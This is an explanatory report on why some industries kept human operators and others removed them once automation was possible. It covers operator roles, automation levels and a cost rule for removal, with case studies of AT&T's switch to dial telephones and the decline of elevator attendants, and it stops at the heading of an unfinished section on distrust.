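# Why some industries kept human operators and others removed them when automation was possible

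## Keeping, reducing and removing operators: the basic distinctions

An operator is a person who runs or supervises a machine or process while it works and can change what it does. Examples include telephone operators, elevator attendants, train drivers, airline pilots and the crews of nuclear control rooms. For more than a century, engineers have built machines that take over parts of these jobs, with results that differ widely between industries. Elevator attendants have almost disappeared because passengers press the buttons themselves, while airliners still have pilots even though an autopilot can fly most of a route.

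People usually explain such differences by a single pressure to keep or remove the operator, such as wages, speed, public trust, law, union bargaining or fear of liability. Each is plausible, and several often act on the same industry at once. Judging between them requires careful wording, because "automation was possible" and "the operator stayed" can each mean several things.

### When full automation is feasible

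In July 1995, a minivan called Navlab 5, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98% of the distance (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). The two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake, according to the university's page *Navlab 5*. The trip showed that a machine could do the normal task of steering along a highway. The whole job of driving also includes braking, steering the other 50 miles, and handling situations that a driver might meet once a year.

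By September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was completing 1,528,823 driverless rides a month in California, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Those cars come close to doing the whole job on the streets where they run, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes them still meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads to 15 US cities. Whether the rides are profitable is a separate question. Nearly half of the miles carry no passenger, though taxis with drivers also drive around empty.

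Feasible full automation, then, means that a machine can do the whole job at a particular site, exceptions included, at acceptable cost and risk, which a successful demonstration alone does not establish. The site matters because the same system can be worth its cost to one business and not to another. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a small bakery considering a camera system to spot spoiled ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and maintain. A chain with hundreds of bakeries could spread the same cost across them and might save money overall. The paper's term for the break-even point is "minimum viable scale", meaning the volume of work at which the machine's average cost falls to that of the human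 labour it replaces.

By the same paper's estimate, only 23% of the US wages that pay for visual tasks were worth automating at the costs of the time. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, later put the share at about 11% for firms acting alone, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. They argue that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to buy a good system that is well short of near-perfect and keep people for the remaining work, even where a machine could technically do everything. Both figures come from models of computer vision and are not counts of what firms did. In both models, the percentage rises when many firms share one system.

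### What an operator supplies

An operator may supply presence, control, the authority to refuse or stop, and responsibility afterwards. *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, shows how rules can treat these separately. One regulation requires a licensed operator to be present at the controls whenever a reactor runs, and another forbids anyone else to manipulate them. The paper also illustrates the authority to refuse, citing an international description of plant operators who turn down a request from the electricity grid because the change in output would put the unit at risk.

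Everyday cases make the differences between them clearer. A passenger who cannot drive a train can still stop it by pulling the emergency cord. A company director may have to answer for an accident at a plant they have never visited.

Lawmakers who require a human often don't make clear which of these they want. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles a person may fill in an automated system. Correcting the machine's errors is a form of control, acting as the backup or emergency stop matches the authority to halt, and taking the liability or blame is responsibility. The "stand-in", who serves as proof that something has been done, and the "warm body", whose purpose is to preserve a job, need little more than presence. The other four roles (giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the pace, and linking the system to its users)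 matter mostly where a machine makes decisions about people, and less where it transports people or makes goods. One person can fill several roles, and some roles do not improve the machine's performance.

### Five outcomes

When a machine takes over much of the work, five things can happen to the person who did it.

Removal is the clearest category. It means that no person has the job of running or watching the individual machine while it works. This is stricter than unattended operation, which means only that nobody is on board or on site while the machine runs. A driverless taxi, for example, is unattended, but someone may still be watching it on a screen.

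In remote operation, a person still supervises or controls the machine, but does so from another place, often for several machines at once. A person who can affect a machine from a distance is not necessarily its operator. The NRC paper contrasts a licensed operator who supervises a reactor from elsewhere with a grid dispatcher whose commands raise and lower its output but who has no duty to watch the reactor.

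Employers may also reduce the number of operators for each machine. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) reports that the US regulator has approved three operators for up to twelve reactors of NuScale's small modular design. Fewer operators per machine need not mean fewer operators in total. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) gives the example of weaving in the 19th century. Machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities.

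Sometimes the operator stays and has effective authority, meaning the time, information, skill and permission to change the outcome. The work may still have changed a great deal. Under supervisory control, for example, the machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in.

The last possibility is a nominal operator, who is formally in charge but lacks at least one of those four things. Nominal operators are hard to tell from real ones from the outside, since both are on the payroll and sit in the same chair. A real operator can also become a nominal one without anyone deciding it. Crootof and colleagues collect evidence of people who approve whatever the machine proposes and of skills that fade from lack of practice. The number of people in a control room is therefore weak evidence of whether an industry has kept real operators or only nominal ones.

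### Five levels of automation

Engineers use scales of automation to describe how work is divided between person and machine. The US nuclear regulator uses a five-level scale from its guidance document NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (current revision O'Hara and Fleger, 2020). The levels apply equally well to ordinary equipment such as a bakery's oven.

| Level | Machine and operator | The oven |
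|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | The operator performs every task | The baker lights the burner, adjusts the heat and takes out the bread |
| 2. Shared operation | The machine performs some tasks, the operator the others | A thermostat holds the temperature; the baker loads, times and unloads |
| 3. Operation by consent | The machine acts when the operator directs or approves, under close watch | The oven signals that the bread is ready and unloads it once the baker presses a button |
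| 4. Operation by exception | The machine runs by itself except in specified situations; the operator approves critical decisions and may intervene | The oven bakes and unloads batch after batch, and asks the baker only when a reading is out of range |
| 5. Autonomous operation | The machine does everything; the operator monitors and provides backup if that is necessary, feasible and permitted | The oven runs all night while the baker glances at a display |

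Consent and exception differ in what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. Choi and Kim define consent as action after explicit approval and exception as action unless someone vetoes it. If the baker has fallen asleep, the consent oven leaves the bread inside and the exception oven takes it out. Their definition of exception is a little looser than the regulator's, which still reserves critical decisions for a person.

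A single number for a whole machine can be misleading, because the machine may be highly automatic in collecting information but entirely manual in acting on it, like an oven with excellent sensors and a hand-operated door. Choi and Kim also borrow the idea of a "tipping point" from the scale for self-driving cars. This is the step at which the duty to take over when something fails passes from the person to the machine. It probably matters more than the other steps for the operator's future, since a person with no duty to take over is much easier to remove.

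Even the top level does not remove the operator, because the table still gives the operator a task there. Whether anyone has to be present depends on other things, such as the size of the hazard. Canada licenses the SLOWPOKE-2, a research reactor with a nominal power of 20 kilowatts, to run unattended in automatic mode. The NRC staff looked for a power reactor that ran autonomously, in the United States or abroad, and found none.

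### When removal pays

Suppose that full automation is feasible in the technical sense. An owner who cares only about money would then remove the operator when

W + G > C + A + P

where W is the wages saved, G the value of any gain in output, C the cost of conversion, A the added expected loss from accidents and P the cost of obtaining permission, all expressed per year. Several of the pressures act through one of these terms. Interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in the tasks around it, raises C. A closed site, where one organisation controls the machines, the routes and who may enter, tends to lower A. P grows where a regulator demands an equivalent level of safety, which means proof that the new way of operating is as safe as the existing one. A can also be negative, if the machine is the safer driver.

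The numbers in this example are invented. A harbour ferry spends $300,000 a year on helmsmen, and without them it could add night crossings worth $100,000 a year. Conversion would cost $1.5 million and permission $500,000, or $150,000 and $50,000 a year over ten years, ignoring interest. The owner expects removal to cause one extra serious accident per century, costing $10 million, which averages $100,000 a year. The gains total $400,000 a year and the costs $300,000, so removing the helmsmen would leave the owner $100,000 a year better off.

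If the rate is instead three extra accidents per century and everything else stays the same, the expected loss rises to $300,000 a year, total costs rise to $500,000, and removal loses $100,000 a year. The decision therefore depends on the accident rate, but the owner could hardly tell the two rates apart from experience, because the chance of seeing no extra accident in ten years is about 90% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Where the accident term is large and uncertain, someone has to use judgement in place of the missing data, and that may be a regulator, an insurer or the travelling public.

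The rule leaves out two things. First, an owner may count only the accident losses that fall on the company, so removing operators can look worthwhile to the owner even when society as a whole would lose by it. Second, removal has to be better than reducing the number of operators, as well as better than the existing arrangement. If one person on shore can watch four ferries, most of the wages are already saved, and removing that last person gains little. Li and colleagues find this logic in their models.

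### Testing whether a pressure decided the outcome

Saying that a pressure decided an outcome means that the outcome would have been different without it, all else being equal. This is easy to check in the ferry's accounts by changing a term and seeing whether the answer changes. We can't change a single factor in history and rerun it, but there are partial substitutes.

One way to investigate why operators were kept or removed is to compare similar cases with different outcomes. If two railways run the same trains with the same signals, and only the one with a strong union keeps its drivers, the union is a plausible cause. The comparison doesn't prove it, because railways that differ in their unions usually also differ in other ways, such as age, politics and ownership.

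Timing can rule out some explanations. A strike that happened after most of the attendants had gone cannot explain why they went. Laws and unions are also not needed to explain why companies kept operators before a machine could do the whole job. But companies act on what they expect, so a law may have effects before it comes into force.

The strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which something outside the parties' control changes conditions in some places but not others. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a study of American telephone operators, is close to a natural experiment. It compares successive cohorts of young women before and after each city's first switch to dial telephones, focusing on cities with fewer than 100,000 people in 1920, where the change typically came all at once. This measures how automation affected workers. To find out why the telephone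 companies automated, researchers would instead need variation in something like wages or labour supply that arose for reasons unrelated to automation.

Another problem is which cases researchers think to study. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operators, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell or, as with telegraph operators, because the technology they served became obsolete. In 2013, Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable. Bessen found that none of them had been completely automated by October 2016, although three years is a short time.

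The elevator attendant, the standard example of a job lost to a machine, is close to unique. Airline pilots are also an unusual case, and they attract attention because it seems surprising that they are still in the cockpit. A sample of such jobs will overstate how often industries keep or remove all their operators, and it will favour explanations with a single dramatic cause. Bessen's count is too low if read as a count of removals, because a census records occupations, not sites. A mine can remove the drivers from all its trucks while truck driving remains one of the most common jobs in the country.

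## Telephone switchboards and the cost of changing everything around a task

In early telephone systems, each subscriber's wire ran to a local exchange, where an operator connected two subscribers by plugging a cord into a switchboard. This task was known as call switching. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, ran its exchanges through regional subsidiaries that together made up the Bell System. By the early 1920s, AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators, most of them young women.

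### From the switchboard to the dial

In a large city, a call usually needed two operators. A lamp lit on the "A" operator's switchboard when a caller was waiting, and she took the request. If her own board could not reach the destination, she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. Some calls between exchanges also went through a "tandem" operator. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator had more to do on each call because she also monitored it, timed it and wrote the billing ticket.

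Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the version that eventually spread, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. The machine took over the switching, but some of the work passed to callers, who now had to enter the number themselves.

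AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after Strowger's invention. Dial telephones made up 32% of the Bell System's total in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The Bell System's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978. A former resident of Farmer City, Illinois, recalls in *Telephones and telephone operators, as telephone exchanges became automated* (2024) that the local company, GTE, which was outside the Bell System, still relied partly on human operators in 1980.

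The number of operators rose by a third during the first decade of automation, then fell in the next. The census counted about 135,000 in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The network was growing, and dial equipment replaced operators only on local calls. Long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies still needed a person.

Feigenbaum and Gross are puzzled that AT&T did not automate faster, because it seemed well placed to do so. It had capital, skilled managers, engineers who knew the technology well, and its own equipment manufacturer, Western Electric.

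### How the work grew with the network

A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 subscribers and about 1.01 billion for 45,000. Doubling the subscribers from 45,000 to 90,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to about 4.05 billion.

Most pairs of subscribers never spoke to each other, but an operator had to be able to connect any two. An exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, so a city with 45,000 needed about five. Operators there had to learn more exchange names, reach more positions on the board and pass more calls through a second or third colleague than operators in smaller cities did.

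In their model, Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual switching rose roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. They did not measure this relationship, and the national figures in their paper suggest a slower rise. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T installed any dial telephones of its own, the number of telephones in the United States rose almost fivefold, yet the number of telephone employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These figures mix cities with villages and count all staff, so they don't refute the claim about large cities.

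### Why one task was so hard to change

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that interdependence kept AT&T from replacing manual switching sooner, even as it was becoming a burden. In their account, AT&T had designed the rest of its business around operators, so replacing them alone would have left some necessary work undone and made other equipment useless. The missing pieces took years to develop, and some needed the cooperation of customers or regulators. A switch that worked well by itself could therefore still have been a bad investment.

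The evidence for the first two premises is strong and comes mostly from AT&T's archives. Call switching affected almost every other part of the business.

| Part of the business | With operators | What dial service required |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The A operator timed calls and wrote tickets | New ways of monitoring calls, and other staff for the paperwork |
| Numbering | Callers spoke an exchange name and a number | Numbers that callers could enter on a dial |
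| Directories | Listings suited to spoken requests | New directories, delivered before the change |
| Handsets | No dial | New telephones for subscribers |
| Buildings | Rooms full of switchboards | Rewired exchanges and sometimes new buildings |
| Customer habits | Callers asked for a connection and got help if they were lost | Lessons in dialling, and another source of help |
| Rates | Operators' wages were the main cost that varied | New accounts for a business with more fixed costs, and regulators' approval for new prices |

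Even a detail as small as numbering could hold up the change to dial service. In a city with several exchanges, a subscriber's number was an exchange name followed by four digits, but a dial had only ten positions. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits. A caller who wanted "Market 4321" could dial M-A-R as 6-2-7, and then 4321. People could keep using the names they knew while the machine received only digits. A city could not have used both Market and Napier as exchange names, however, because both would have been dialed as 6-2-7. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that dial service might not have been possible without this idea of adding letters to the dial.

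AT&T also had to connect the new exchanges to the old ones, since a subscriber with a dial might want to call someone without one. Engineers developed partly mechanical switchboards to link the two systems. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation. The "cutover" itself took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the manual boards and connected them to the machines.

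Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs of this reorganisation by combining cutover dates with census records from 1910 to 1940. They studied 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a city after its cutover with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted, and adjusted for population and for trends within each state. The number of female operators fell after a cutover by what Feigenbaum and Gross call nearly 50%, although their coefficient of −0.443 in natural logarithms corresponds to about 36%. The number of clerks rose by about 10%, electrical engineers by 14% and managers by 9%, while the number of electricians fell by 10%.

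These results support the claim that the companies reorganised when they automated. They are weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay, because they describe what happened after each cutover. The argument about the delay depends on evidence from the archives.

Feigenbaum and Gross also built a mathematical model to show how a single task can delay mechanisation across a firm. In the model, a monopolist carries out several activities, each of which involves its own task and a shared task (here, call switching). The firm can mechanise any task for a fixed price, which lowers its running costs. It also saves money wherever an activity's own task and the shared task use the same technology, because the two are then compatible.

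Suppose, with invented numbers, that a telephone firm must do the switching and ten other activities. For each activity, mechanising the switching saves 5 cents per call, mechanising the activity itself saves another 5, and keeping the two matched, both manual or both mechanised, is worth 8. A firm that mechanises only the switching gains 5 cents and loses 8 on each activity, so it would lose money even if the machine were free. A firm that mechanises everything saves 10 cents per activity and keeps the match, but it must buy eleven machines, which pays only if it handles enough calls to spread the cost. The firm stays fully manual until its market grows or the machines get better or cheaper, and then it changes everything at once.

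Such a trap can arise in the model, but nobody has measured what a good fit was worth to AT&T. AT&T also changed less abruptly than the firm in the model, running manual and dial exchanges side by side for almost sixty years.

### Why small exchanges came last

Interdependence explains less about the years after 1919. AT&T gradually developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and each conversion made the next one easier. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow spread mainly to the size of local markets. In 1917, AT&T's engineering department recommended mechanical switching for large cities with several exchanges, where it expected to need 70–80% fewer operators, and recommended keeping manual switching in smaller cities.

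If manual costs rise with the square of the number of subscribers, so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper. A city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much, but the model treats the cost of conversion as the same for both. Small exchanges would therefore have to wait for better equipment or more subscribers.

The order of conversion fits this account. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample, ranked by 1910 population, 98% had at least partly converted by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it finally stopped using switchboard operators. Small places also held many people, since 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also slowed installation, but they were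 too short to explain a lag of decades.

The earliest users of Strowger's system fit this pattern less well. They were a few independent companies, which installed it especially in small rural exchanges where it was hard to provide manual service around the clock. A village with few calls at night could not justify paying an operator to wait for them. The attraction was probably the extra service (G in the earlier rule for when removal pays) more than the wages saved (W), since the alternative could be no service at all.

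### Other explanations for the delay

The simplest alternative explanation is that the machines weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no material saving and no better service than operators gave, and machines took roughly another decade to match operators on speed and errors. By this report's definition of feasible full automation, mechanical switching in big cities was probably not feasible until about 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that the technology was immature, but they treat its improvement as part of fitting the machine and the business together, so it is difficult to say how much of the first thirty years of delay was due to interdependence and how much to an unfinished machine. The technology's immaturity also makes the ninety-year delay less strange, since the delay is counted from the invention, before AT&T had a product it could use everywhere.

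AT&T's managers complained of a shortage of operators. One internal memo in 1930 warned that if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years. Feigenbaum and Gross found no relationship between how early a city converted and how tight its labour market was, using the share of young women with jobs as a proxy. Young women's employment rates also did not change before cities converted, although the share working as telephone operators was rising quickly. They conclude that the shortage came from AT&T's own growth. AT&T's hiring rules made it worse, because the company wanted young women with particular manners and schooling and hired no Black operators until after 1940. The evidence against a general labour shortage is fairly good, though an employment rate is a rough measure of how hard it was to recruit.

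Wages are harder to rule out because the census did not record them until 1940, so there is no comparable record of what women earned in each city before its cutover. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a companion study, found that richer cities were more likely to have converted by 1940, but it had to use incomes reported in that year's census. High wages may have encouraged automation, or both may have been features of prosperous cities.

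The evidence that monopoly regulation slowed automation is mixed. State regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. But the same rules rewarded investment in equipment, because a company could use the expense to justify higher rates, and newspapers often reported rate increases when exchanges switched to automatic service. Slow automation abroad also counts against a purely American explanation. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991, both under state-owned postal services.

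This comparison is less useful for judging monopoly, since neither country offers a competitive market to compare with AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross admit that they can't determine what would have happened under competition. The independent companies are a better clue. Thousands of them entered the American market after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and they could buy Strowger's equipment, but only a handful did over the next 25 years. Competition evidently did not make the early machines attractive to most companies.

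Some customers resented having to dial their own calls. Telephone companies responded with newspaper and radio campaigns, demonstrations and announcements before films, and they made special arrangements for people who refused to dial. These efforts added to the cost of conversion. However, the evidence is anecdotal and gives little reason to think that customers' dislike determined when companies converted. A wrong number was a nuisance, but it didn't pose the physical danger that people feared from some unattended machines.

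Political opposition came too late to explain the early delay. Newspapers reported operators' job losses with each installation, and the controversy led to government reports and then congressional hearings, where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. By the time Congress heard testimony in 1940, 60% of Bell telephones already had dials. Unions don't seem to have protected local operators either. Cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have had a cutover by 1940, after adjusting for population and other characteristics. That could mean managers automated to escape unions, but unionization was only weakly linked to when cutovers happened, and company-run unions had replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s.

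### What happened to the operators

The companion study examines how automation affected women who already worked as operators and younger women who might otherwise have become operators. It uses the same cutover dates, which Feigenbaum and Gross collected from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Similar cities sometimes converted years apart for reasons specific to each city. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

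Following the existing operators was difficult because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a cutover.

Ten years later, women whose exchange had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, about a third below the rate otherwise expected. The effect was modest in absolute terms because turnover was up to 40% a year and most operators would have left anyway. Those who had stayed longer lost more. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job a decade later. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying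 occupation.

In an earlier survey by the US Women's Bureau, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again a year later, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

The number of young women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50–80% after a cutover. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by white, American-born women of that age, the group AT&T mostly recruited from. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, went to older and more experienced operators.

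Yet the employment rate of later cohorts barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.8 to +0.9). Operators' jobs had fallen by 0.66 points on the same scale, so this estimate alone cannot rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth of other occupations makes that unlikely. Among employed young women, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before.

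According to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, women aged 19 to 22 generally found other work at similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying jobs. Young women's employment did fall after cutovers in the cities where the Depression hit hardest.

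## Elevators and public trust in unattended machines

Customers' dislike of dialling did little to delay automatic telephone exchanges, but many people believe that distrust did far more to delay the automatic elevator, where a fault could injure the rider. Henn's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a radio report that compares elevators with self-driving cars, gives the usual account, in which engineers had built a driverless elevator by 1900 but passengers who found no attendant inside walked back out. A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators led building owners to demand a change. Manufacturers then won the public over with friendly advertisements, recorded voices and a red stop button.

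The automatic elevators of 1900 were suitable only for small buildings, and some of the features that reassured passengers are much older than the strike. This casts doubt on the account that automatic elevators were ready half a century before people would ride in them, and that attendants kept their jobs because passengers wanted them there.

### What the elevator of 1900 could do

Lee Gray, an architectural historian whom Henn interviewed, has traced the technology through patents and trade journals. In the first push-button designs, from 1886, the rider had to hold a button down until the car arrived, according to his Elevator World series, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In 1891 Andrew Coyle applied for a patent on a car with one button per floor. The rider pushed a button once, and the car stopped by itself. A passenger's weight on the car's floor disabled the call buttons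 on the landings, so the car could serve only one person or group at a time.

Otis, a leading American manufacturer, sold an automatic elevator for private houses from 1898, and small apartment buildings also used such machines. Its engineer John Ihlder had designed a "floor controller", a drum that turned in step with the motor, slowed the car near the chosen floor and then stopped it. The car could not move while a door was open. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined the machine in 1902 and recommended its designers for a medal. According to Gray, the institute's committee thought an elevator without an attendant was much harder to design than one with an attendant, because an attendant could use judgement and correct mistakes.

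Removing the attendant was therefore feasible in a house by about 1900, but an office tower needed a more capable elevator. Early automatic cars stopped level with the landing only at fairly low speeds, and they answered one call at a time. In a hypothetical example, a car that takes a minute to deliver one rider and return to the lobby delivers 30 people in the half-hour before work starts. An attended car that takes three minutes but carries 12 people per trip delivers 120, so a building with automatic cars would need four times as many shafts.

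### What the attendant did

In a busy building the attendant had at least seven tasks, and engineers took more than fifty years to mechanise them all.

| Task | How the attendant did it | What took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping level with the floor | Moved a handle and judged the distance | Floor controllers on slow cars (1898); automatic levelling on fast cars (early 1920s) |
| Choosing the stops | Listened to passengers and watched a signal panel | "Collective control", which stored calls and answered them in order (1925) |
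| Spacing the cars | Left the end floors at regular intervals | Circuits that assigned one car to each call (1925); electronic control for rush hours (about 1950) |
| Skipping floors when full | Used a non-stop switch | Sensors for weight or occupied floor space |
| Working the doors | Opened and closed them, watching for people in the way | Powered doors (1920s); doors that needed no attendant (about 1948) |
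| Handling emergencies | Cut the power, or ran the car with its doors open | Stop button, alarm bell and a speaker link to an engineer |
| Reassuring and directing people | Talked to them | Recorded messages (1954) |

Stopping an elevator level with the floor took skill. According to the Museum of American Heritage (2003), good attendants did it in one smooth movement, while poor ones jerked the car up and down until the floors matched. In the 1920s, Otis solved this problem for fast elevators by having a second motor take over for the final approach.

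Collective control dealt with much of the traffic problem. If a car was going down from the eighth floor and people were waiting to go down from the fifth and third, it stopped at both floors. When several cars ran together, only one answered each call, and more cars came into service as demand rose. In 1925, Otis engineers applied for patents on versions with and without an attendant. In the attended version, Gray explains, the attendant normally pressed buttons for passengers, operated the doors and started the car. The attendant could also stop the car, reverse it or skip floors, which in Gray's view reflected the inventors' reluctance to leave large buildings without an operator.

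Doors remained an obstacle. On attended cars, they opened automatically and the attendant closed them with a lever, but passengers riding without an attendant had to open and close both the car door and the shaft door by hand. The manufacturers didn't explain the difference. Gray, in a later part of *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, suggests that the powered doors of the time may not have been safe enough without someone watching them. Builders typically did not install passenger-operated elevators in high-traffic buildings.

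### The first offices without attendants

Nichols, who works for Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas (*The Evolution of Elevators*). "First" must mean the first in an office building, because Otis was already selling operatorless elevators in 1898. The 1948 date presumably refers to doors that could also close safely without an attendant. Four operatorless elevators followed in October 1950 in the California Company Building in New Orleans, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW: The Autotronic Elevator* (2011).

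Another early system went into an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5% more to install than attended cars. Its controls favoured upward trips in the morning and downward trips at the end of the day.

Even people inside Otis disagreed about whether the problem had been solved. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, applied for a patent on a system for remote operation, with a camera in each car and attendants at a console in the lobby. He argued that elevators without operators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic, as quoted in Gray's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. Some practical problems did remain, including how to detect a full car. An attendant could see that a car was full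 and skip the next floor, but weight sensors did not reliably show how much room was left. In 1953 the engineer Charles Lerch proposed a floor of small sprung panels that would detect how much of it people were standing on.

Fully automatic elevators therefore became feasible in busy office buildings around 1950, which accounts for most of the supposed fifty-year delay. Otis had most of the parts by 1925, however, so a shorter delay still needs explaining. Manufacturers may have put off combining the parts because they expected passengers to object. They also had few new towers to sell to during the Depression and the war. The California Company Building, for example, ended a two-decade pause in commercial office construction in New Orleans.

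### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, about 11,000 elevator operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to the Timaru Herald's first-day report, *Liftmen Strike* (1945). The historian Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York* puts the eventual number of strikers at 15,000, including doormen, porters and firemen. More than 1.5 million people stayed off work. Freeman reports that the strike cost the economy an estimated $100 million and reduced federal tax collections by $8 million a day. Henn's report mistakenly describes the $100 million as lost taxes.

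The strike showed owners how much they depended on their attendants, but automatic elevators might not have protected them. About 250,000 clothing workers stayed away because they refused either to cross picket lines or to climb the stairs, according to the Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945). Freeman calls respect for picket lines "an unwritten law" among the garment unions, and Parziale's thesis on the strike (2021) also emphasises this solidarity. Working elevators would not have brought in the workers who refused to cross picket lines, and porters and firemen could still have picketed a building that had no attendants.

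New York had also had elevator strikes before. *Elevator Men Quit, N. Y. Climbs Stairs*, a newspaper report from soon after the First World War, describes owners responding to a strike by looking for the women who had run the elevators during the war. *Our History*, by the union 32BJ SEIU, lists further strikes in 1934 and 1936. None of these strikes led to automatic elevators across the city's offices, presumably because owners could not yet buy a suitable machine, as they could by 1950.

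The early installations were in Dallas, New Orleans and Evanston rather than New York, which suggests that New York's 1945 strike did not cause the switch to elevators without attendants. The strike could still have hastened adoption. An arbitrator imposed terms that favoured the strikers, which probably made attendants more expensive. Manufacturers knew that New York was a large market, so they might have developed the new system with the city in mind and sold it first to whoever was putting up a building. Henn offers no evidence that owners demanded it.

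### How quickly the attendants went

Atkinson and Wu counted 114,473 elevator operators in the 1950 census and "essentially zero" by 1990, according to the Sun Journal's *Study debunks fears about automation* (2017). In *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a 1963 news report reposted by Realtime1960s, the president of the building workers' union said that New York had 35,000 elevator men in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71%. The union president's figures aren't census counts, and because they begin five years after the strike, they can't show whether it changed the trend.

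The savings were large enough to explain much of this decline. In 1963 the managers of the Empire State Building were about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, or about $34,500 each, and dismiss 65 of the building's 100 operators. They expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed, ignoring interest. The choice was much easier for owners of new buildings, where automatic elevators cost only slightly more than attended ones. This difference probably explains why attendants lasted longer in older buildings.

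Some elevators still have attendants. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes one in Minneapolis who runs a 1926 elevator and knows most of the riders by name. It also describes attendants at the Churchill Downs racecourse who give directions and discreetly check wristbands. When New York's transit authority announced plans to reassign two dozen operators from five deep subway stations, people protested. Union contracts may have saved other jobs, but evidently not most of those in New York.

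These survivors are too few to undermine Bessen's finding that the occupation disappeared largely because of automation. Bessen's own distinction between automation and self-service is a stronger reason to question that finding, but "automation" is still a fair name for what happened. In Bessen's example of self-service, an airport ticket kiosk moves work from the agent to the traveller and may not reduce it. Elevator passengers also took over some of the attendant's work, especially when they had to close the doors themselves. But in a modern elevator, pressing a button takes about as long as telling an attendant the floor, and machines do nearly everything else.

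### How much distrust can explain

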